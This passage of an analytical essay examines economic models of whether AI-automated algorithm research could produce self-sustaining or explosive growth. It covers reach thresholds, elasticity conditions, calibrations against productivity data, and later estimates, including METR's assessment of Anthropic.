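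In this example, whether agents pass human reach depends on a different threshold. Once their reach is 1, everything that people could find has been found, so the total is 1 and the next generation's reach is 0.7k. This is above 1 only if k is above 1.43. With k = 1.2, even if people kept working until they had found everything they could, the agents' final reach would rise only from 0.60 to 0.84. If someone gave this laboratory an agent with a reach of 1.1, its finds would produce a successor with a reach of only 0.96, although f·k is above 1 there.

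The shape of the tree matters as much as k. Suppose 80% of the improvements within human reach are in the lower half of the tree, and k is 1.4. The reproduction number is then 1.12 in the lower half and 0.28 in the upper half. Reach goes from 0 to 0.28, 0.59, 0.87 and 0.94, and settles at 0.97. The second step is larger than the first, so progress accelerates at first, but the acceleration ends as soon as the agents run out of easy improvements.

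Cunningham and Shetty call this version "just a proof of concept". Nobody has measured k, the minimum or the shape of the tree. Cunningham and Shetty also state the condition in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the horizon makes agents enough better at optimisation that the next generation's horizon more than doubles. This condition is easier to measure, but one would first have to subtract the progress between generations that comes from people and additional chips.

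### Feedback as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues set aside the tree and describe the same feedback with elasticities. A rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, affects later research in two ways. It makes further improvements harder or easier to find, as in Jones's model of research, and it makes AI more capable, which helps laboratories find more of them. Write φ for the first effect, as Jones does, and C for AI capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

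φ + (elasticity of new improvements to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The threshold is 1, as it is for φ alone in Jones's model, because growth speeds up only if new improvements increase by a larger percentage than the existing stock does.

For example, let φ be 0.5, so a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%. Suppose the same rise also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the flow by 0.3%. The flow then rises by 1.1% in total, which is more than the 1% rise in efficiency, so growth speeds up. Without the effect through AI, the flow rises by only 0.5%, and growth fades.

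This is a weaker claim than an *intelligence explosion*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies models of explosive growth, also notes that self-improvement could produce important growth without an explosion. Even an explosion can take a long time if the sum, E, is only slightly above 1. If E is constant, A becomes infinite after 1/((E − 1)·g) years, where g is the initial annual growth rate. If efficiency initially triples every year, g is 1.1, and A becomes infinite after 1.8 years with E = 1.5, nine years with E = 1.1 and 91 years with E = 1.01.

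### Growth spurts

The elasticities needn't stay constant, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. In their two-algorithm example of a growth spurt, the computing costs add up as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Write w for the second algorithm's share of the total cost, which is the only part that AI can reduce. A 1% rise in A₂ raises overall efficiency by w percent, so the feedback weakens as the second algorithm gets cheaper and w shrinks. The shrinking of w also slows overall progress directly, which adds a term of −(1 − w) to the condition. With φ = 0.5 and a loop strength of 1 when the second algorithm accounts for the whole cost, the sum is

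0.5 + w − (1 − w).

Suppose the second algorithm starts with 90% of the cost:

| Improvement in the second algorithm | Its share of the cost (w) | Overall efficiency | Sum (acceleration if above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 times | 75% | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 10 times | 47% | 5.3 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10.0 | −0.50 |

Progress speeds up until overall efficiency is 2.5 times its starting value, and then slows down. At that point AI can still deliver a further fourfold gain, but ever more slowly. Progress resumes only if AI starts to improve the first algorithm too.

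A low ceiling on the second algorithm's own efficiency would also end the spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking whether a change works takes few resources, such as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller boosts for new architectures. Cunningham and Shetty make the same guess about reach when they draw pre-training as a top-heavy tree.

The acceleration might also be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, useful in the wider economy. The condition includes only the narrow ones. AI's ability to optimise training code could therefore accelerate while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm grew at the old rate.

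### Fifteen percent against nine

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single quantity. The condition is then a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1.

The *return to research* is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1.

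A model trained with 2.7 times as much computing power scores about 6.5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since C is the exponential of that index, the elasticity of capability to computing power is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's researchers 15% more productive.

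The estimate of the actual effect uses a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. At the threshold, 16 points would have multiplied research effort by e^(16/6.5), or about 12.

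The fourfold gain is the weakest input. The engineers estimated it themselves, Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and it comes from the document Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth 2% to 4%. Also, if half of research effort consists of experiments that AI doesn't speed up, a fourfold gain in labour perhaps only doubles the total, and each point is worth 4%.

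But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the first eight points did nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

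The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the threshold depends on which one they use. These values keep their assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
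| 3 times (used in the calibration) | Pre-training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% is enough, which reverses the conclusion. Estimates for all stages are arguably the right ones because the index scores finished models, but the two in the table are far apart. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since laboratories began running so many coding agents, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

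The return to research also matters after full automation. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional inference that an explosion follows if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs that produced them. A return of 1 is the boundary. The inference assumes that a sudden increase in AI researchers would be as useful as the gradual increases of the past. Limits on how much research can run in parallel are a reason to doubt that assumption.

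An estimate based on spending is more pessimistic. Under the conversion from quality to quantity, K·C^γ, the middle number is γ times the share of the research budget that goes to running AI models. If γ is 0.3, that share would have to be at least 51% to reach the threshold. If γ is 0.15, even 100% would fall just short. However, this calculation treats a better model as more copies of an old one, and the results on the Erdős problems are evidence against that.

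Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback isn't currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. In a later note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calibration supports little more than these conclusions, because a different growth estimate easily moves the threshold below 9%.

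### Loops through hardware and the economy

The calibration holds computing power fixed, but better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and it can also help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors that help one another. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

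Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware raises the flow of new ideas in its own sector by 0.5% and in the other sector by 0.6%. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.5 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the flow of ideas in each rises by 1.1%. The general condition, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt, is that the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these elasticities exceeds 1. In this example, the eigenvalue is the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, or 1.1.

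In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, add that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much more slowly.

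The 13% figure seems very low, in large part because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so a shortage of human work in the other 87% never caps output. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, and find that growth can still become explosive with them, but only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They say the result shows only what is possible, and that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode.

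These percentages also can't be compared with reach, because tasks recur but each discovery is made only once. If people's find rate is 1, an agent with a reach of 13% gives a one-time gain of only 0.14 units of human work.

### What a stalled agent says about its successors

Cunningham and colleagues count the diminishing returns of autonomous agents among the best evidence against an acceleration. In an appendix, they separate two loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI models more capable. In the second, better algorithms make models cheaper to run, so a laboratory gets more agent labour from the same chips. The second loop vanishes if additional agent labour adds nothing, and results from the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that it is weak, because agents found almost nothing more after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

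The first loop remains, and a single model's plateau isn't evidence for or against it. The disagreement is over how much Opus 4.8's findings will improve its successor, and everyone in this debate could accept that running Opus 4.8 itself for longer is pointless.

The improvements agents have found so far are small compared with the usual rate of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Opus 4.8's total gain of less than 1.5% on the speedrun equals about five days of progress, and the 11% that Karpathy's agent saved equals about six weeks. The combined effect of agents could be much larger, because laboratories run them on many pieces of code at once, and most of that code is less heavily tuned than the speedrun. But if each generation of agents contributes only a few days or weeks of progress, later generations would have to contribute far more before agents could keep AI progress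 going alone.

Defenders of an acceleration reply that reach is growing quickly. New models have solved mathematical problems on which their predecessors repeatedly failed, and the dynamic model allows for an acceleration once reach passes the human limit. These solutions show that λ rises from one generation to the next, but not that the agents' own finds raised it. People, chips and training data may have caused most of the increase, so k could be small even though reach is growing fast. An acceleration past the human limit also requires that there be many improvements that people could never have found. There may be few of these for a program with a known maximum speed, and nobody knows how many there are for the design of learning algorithms.

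A further doubt concerns scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others that found that algorithmic efficiency had grown 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where T is computing power for training. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. Agents could then make brilliant discoveries that nobody can use yet. On the other hand, laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If chips became scarce, they could direct their agents towards methods that work at a small scale.

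### Estimates since September 2026

Later estimates of the feedback range from far too weak to already visible. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from late September, the futurist and novelist Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The shortfall is a factor of only 1.8 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, but it grows to 7 if one replaces the fourfold productivity gain with a twofold one and assumes that labour makes up half of research effort. Both changes are reasonable, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

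In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which had commissioned it. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose twice as fast over the past year as before, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) says the pace has doubled since October 2025 and argues that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way.

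A doubled pace is the strongest sign of feedback so far, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because outside inputs kept growing. Suppose they tripled over the year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for the industry, and that the flow of discoveries is proportional to research effort. With the same AI and algorithms but last year's staff and chips, the laboratory would have a third of the research effort and a third of the new pace. Progress would then have slowed to two thirds of the old pace. It would have sped up without the added inputs only if those inputs had less than doubled over the year. The 80% doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, since the earlier pace already depended on growing inputs.

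Outsiders can't check the estimate either. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. invertedpassion notes that a company about to sell shares to the public has an interest in showing an acceleration. METR's finding would be much easier to interpret if Anthropic disclosed how fast its research staff and computing power had grown over the same year. Cunningham and colleagues had asked laboratories to publish similar data in September.
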